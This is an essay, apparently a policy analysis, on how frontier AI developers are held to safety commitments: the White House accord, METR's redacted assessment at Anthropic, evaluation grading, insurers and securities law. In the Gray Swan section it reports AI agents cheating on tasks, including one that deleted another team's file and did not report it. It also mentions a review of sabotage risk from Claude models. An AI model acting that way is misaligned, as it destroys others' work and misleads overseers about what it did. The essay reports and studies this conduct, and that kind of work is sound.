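The White House accord has the nearest deadline. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a four-point plan on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The plan had no dates until December, when the companies agreed some with the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim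 to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These promises are easier to keep than the G20's because a chief executive can hire an auditor without parliamentary approval. The companies will probably meet most of the deadlines. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

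The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That threat could encourage the companies to take the accord seriously. The accord could also make binding rules less likely, because visible progress on a voluntary plan gives politicians a reason not to legislate, as IOSCO's code for rating agencies did in 2006.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI models in August 2026 but did not release it publicly. Secrecy may keep dangerous test questions from circulating, but outsiders can't judge whether a company has followed a method they haven't read.

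### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Some countries must accept an IMF stability assessment, but no organisation can examine an AI developer on those terms. The nearest practice so far is voluntary. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. That comes to more than 27 person-weeks, over twice what an IMF team of five or six spends on a two-week visit.

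METR therefore had plenty of time with a single company. Its rights were much weaker than its access.

| | IMF stability assessment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can the subject refuse? | Not if the country is on the mandatory list | Yes |
| Can it withhold evidence? | In practice, since assessors depend on the authorities | Yes, Anthropic could decline individual requests |
| Who decides the findings? | The IMF | METR |
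| Who can keep findings from the public? | The country can refuse publication, and the IMF can delete market-sensitive information | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Who pays? | The IMF | METR took no payment from Anthropic, but received free use of its models |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the finding the same day. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

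The redactions matter because the published evidence supports very different conclusions. In METR's main benchmark analysis, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but uncertainty in the scores alone allowed for anything between 1.5 and 2.8 times. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, which is nearly triple the earlier rate. The conclusion of "about twice" depends on METR's judgement of material that outsiders can't see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

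METR won the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of IMF reports seldom learn as much about what the IMF has left out.

The best argument for giving assessors deep access comes from comparing the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, which no one without that access could have done. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, with a true figure above two also plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's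 mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The declaration appeared in an amended S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The timing suggests that METR had some influence. But Anthropic attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. Its lawyers also had their own reasons to be careful in a securities filing. METR may have affected the decision itself, only its timing, or neither.

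Anthropic has kept inviting METR back despite criticism. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed an Anthropic report on whether Claude models might sabotage their users' or developers' work. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic has since given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, while keeping the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is a good record for a voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic was the company most willing to take part, so we can infer little from it about how a reluctant company would behave.

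### Making such an assessment compulsory

Compulsory outside assessment would first need a right of entry. Assessments would take place on a fixed schedule or when a model reached a set level of capability, and the developer would have to answer the assessor's requests or face a penalty. Without that right, the companies with the most to hide can decline to be assessed.

It would also need a different rule on secrets. Anthropic has some reason to worry about helping its rivals, and full publication might speed up the research that concerns METR. But the company that benefits from a redaction shouldn't be the only one to decide on it. A public authority could receive the full report and rule on disputed passages. It could also release them after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors.

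Paying evaluators without compromising their independence is harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. METR met this condition by working without a fee, which a small non-profit can hardly do for every large developer at once. The accord instead has each company hire its own auditor. Credit rating agencies also took fees from the firms whose securities they rated, and this conflict of interest was one reason for the EU's 2009 law. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the AI auditors, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation rule. A levy on developers, with a public body choosing the assessor, would remove the most obvious problem, which is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

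Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American brokers. It has power over them because most must join it before they can deal with the public, and because a government agency oversees its rules. If an AI body were private like FINRA but membership were voluntary, its standards would be closer to the network's present guidance than to a regulator's rules.

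Finally, the assessor would need an agreed method. METR measured the pace of research at one company, largely with methods it chose itself. The AI evaluation network's document wouldn't have helped much, because it covers automated benchmark tests. A compulsory assessment that began now would have to rely on the assessor's judgement for most of the important questions.

### Could the network grade its own members?

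The Basel Committee grades its members' rules. Members of the AI evaluation network never promised to adopt its guidance, so the network has no rules to grade, but it could grade their evaluation reports. Several member institutes publish tests of AI models, and officials from other institutes could compare each report with the network's guidance.

AISI lists several points on which the members already agree, including stating the purpose of a test, describing each evaluation separately, giving uncertainty estimates and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. A grader can easily check all of these from the published report, without seeing any dangerous material. Checking other points, such as whether the evaluator read enough transcripts, would need confidential access to the files.

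Suppose an institute publishes a report on a model's hacking ability that is good in every respect except that it doesn't record how the evaluators tried to get the best performance out of the model. Readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. If the network used the Basel Committee's four-step scale and gave that component the second-lowest grade, the Committee's usual rule would limit the overall grade to largely compliant at best. The institute would then have an incentive to add the missing record, which would take very little effort.

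Basel's experience suggests that such grades would lead to small changes. An institute controls its own reports, as the Korean supervisor controlled its detailed regulations, so it could correct them before publication. More uniform reports would also be easier for buyers and courts to compare.

The members have several reasons to refuse to have their work graded. The network's guidance is only a few months old, and the institutes haven't agreed how flexible a report template should be. Institutes with much larger staffs would get better grades for that reason alone. The American member has tested Chinese models and published unfavourable results, and a poor grade from foreign colleagues would give the Chinese companies an easy way to dismiss those results. According to NIST, the American member participates partly to promote approaches that reflect American values and counter authoritarian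 influence, an aim that is hard to reconcile with letting a foreign panel grade its work. Developers might also become less willing to let institutes see unreleased models if reports had to disclose more about the tests.

Even if the members agreed, the grades would apply to the testers, so a developer whose model failed a well-run test could still release it. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the 2025 name change as a move towards measurement science. Members who welcomed that change may not want to start policing one another.

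### Gray Swan's public scores

Private organisations already publish scores for developers' models. On 1 December 2026 the American security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and contains reports on 78 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If those rates held for a company's own work, which isn't guaranteed, the company could expect cheating in about 8 of every 1,000 tasks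 with Astra and 628 with Gemini.

Differences of this size could well influence developers, because the scores are published with the models' names. A sales team can use them against a rival, and an engineer can cite them when asking for more time to fix a fault.

It is too early to find such an effect. The public ranking can't have caused Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, to score 8.0%, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Google released Neon before Gray Swan launched the tracker. Google had its own reasons to reduce cheating, since customers dislike agents that only pretend to finish their work. The two models may also differ in size and purpose. Another recent Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 18.6%. A better test of influence would be whether the developers with the worst scores improve more on Gray Swan's benchmarks over the next year than on similar tests that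 nobody publishes.

Even that test has a weakness, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known kind of scenario without making it more honest elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to make this harder. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the test, although reproducibility is one of the network's main principles. Readers have to trust Gray Swan, much as they have to trust METR.

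The tracker also has no pass mark. Banks can act on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list because a country is either on it or not, but a buyer who sees a cheating rate of 8% has no threshold for deciding what to do.

### Corporate buyers and insurers

Gray Swan hopes that its results will help businesses judge the risk of using a model, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Large customers could also write a test into their contracts, as a public agency can.

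There is no clear public example of a corporate buyer that requires tests under the network's document or *NIST AI 800-2*. Some buyers ask suppliers for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification shows that a company has procedures for dealing with AI risks, but not that anyone has tested a particular model well. Big customers also run trials on their own data, and usually learn more about a model's usefulness from these than from a general benchmark.

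Buyers may become more demanding as AI agents take on work where mistakes are expensive. Banks are likely to be among the first, because their supervisors expect them to check the models they buy. If a supervisor accepted tests under a particular norm as adequate, banks would have a reason to ask developers for those tests. The grey list works in a similar way, because banks act on it partly to be able to explain themselves to someone else. Most other companies have no such supervisor and mainly want a model that is capable and cheap.

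Insurers have a more direct interest, since they pay when something goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, comes closest to enforcing a named norm. In 2025 it published its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and it links insurance to an AIUC-1 audit that includes technical tests. This shows that an insurer can give a test financial consequences. But AIUC-1 does not come from a government network, and it mostly covers products that other companies build on general-purpose models.

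Most insurers can take the easier option of refusing the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. They also have few past losses to show whether a well-tested model deserves a lower premium. Suppose an insurer charges a company $2 million a year to cover its AI agents and offers 10% off for an approved evaluation. That saves the company $200,000, enough to cover a $100,000 test but not a $1 million one. Until insurers have enough claims data to justify larger discounts, they will probably encourage cheap tests more than thorough ones.

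### Safety thresholds in a share prospectus

Securities law can hold a developer to its public claims much more firmly than a customer can. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement was materially false or misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The statutory protection for forecasts doesn't apply to a company's first public offering, though courts may excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings.

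Anthropic's statement about its threshold in the amended S-1 therefore differs in kind from one in a blog post. If a company wrote in such a filing that its models were below a threshold, while its own staff thought the models had probably passed it, investors could have a claim. An outside evaluation by a recognised method would help the company show that it had a reasonable basis for the statement.

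If a developer sells $10 billion of new shares and the price falls by 20% when a false safety claim comes to light, buyers might recover up to $2 billion. Better evaluations costing $10 million would cover their cost if they reduced the chance of that loss by half a percentage point.

But the law punishes developers for making false claims about their tests, not for testing poorly. A developer can reduce its exposure by testing more carefully, or by claiming less and adding warnings, which costs less. A company can't omit a risk that matters to investors, but it can describe the risk in general terms and promise no particular method of evaluation. California's law on safety frameworks creates the same incentive to claim less.

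Investors may also welcome news that the threshold has been crossed, although Anthropic set it as a warning that AI was speeding up AI research. To them, the news suggests that the company is pulling ahead of its rivals. Shareholders rewarded thinly capitalised banks in much the same way before 2008.

### When a rival stops testing

Developers have written down what they might do if competitors were less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 similarly let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without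 equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Both companies have since revised their policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic began to separate the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

The clauses can be read as sensible limits on a sacrifice that would achieve nothing, or as advance notice that each company's standards depend on those of its least careful rival. The second reading seems closer to how such a clause would work under commercial pressure, because the company itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. The duty to announce an adjustment is still valuable, because it prevents a company from weakening its standards in secret.

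These clauses concern safeguards, such as protection against misuse or theft of a model. They don't allow a company to stop evaluating. OpenAI would need good evaluations of its own model and its rival's to use its clause honestly. An evaluation norm could therefore survive a decline in other standards.

The greater threat to testing is the time it takes. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Suppose a full evaluation costs a developer $5 million and delays a release by two weeks. If its rivals run the same tests, the developer loses $10 million in business from the delay, since they are waiting too. If they don't, customers switch and it loses $80 million. It expects skipping the tests to cost $40 million in fines, lawsuits and damage to its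 reputation. The developer will therefore test while its rivals do, at a total cost of $15 million, and stop when they stop, because testing would then cost $85 million.

A shared testing body would help by making every member wait and showing each what the others had done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, and a company can accept a slowdown more easily if its competitors slow down too. But the body would have to include the companies most likely to go ahead without waiting. Six Seoul signatories have no framework on METR's list, and three of them (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) are Chinese. China is not a member of the AI evaluation network. An agreement among American developers to delay their releases could also violate competition law unless the government approved it.

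Governments face a weaker version of the same problem. The network's members never promised to apply its guidance, so they have no promise to abandon. EU law does impose a duty to evaluate, which the EU could relax, as it relaxed its market risk rules for banks when the United States fell behind. It has less reason to do so for AI. European banks compete with American banks that follow American capital rules, but an American developer that sells its model in the EU must meet the same evaluation duty as a European one. A company can't escape the duty by moving abroad unless it also gives up European customers. Pressure to relax the duty is more likely to come from those customers, if developers start to release their best models later in Europe than elsewhere.
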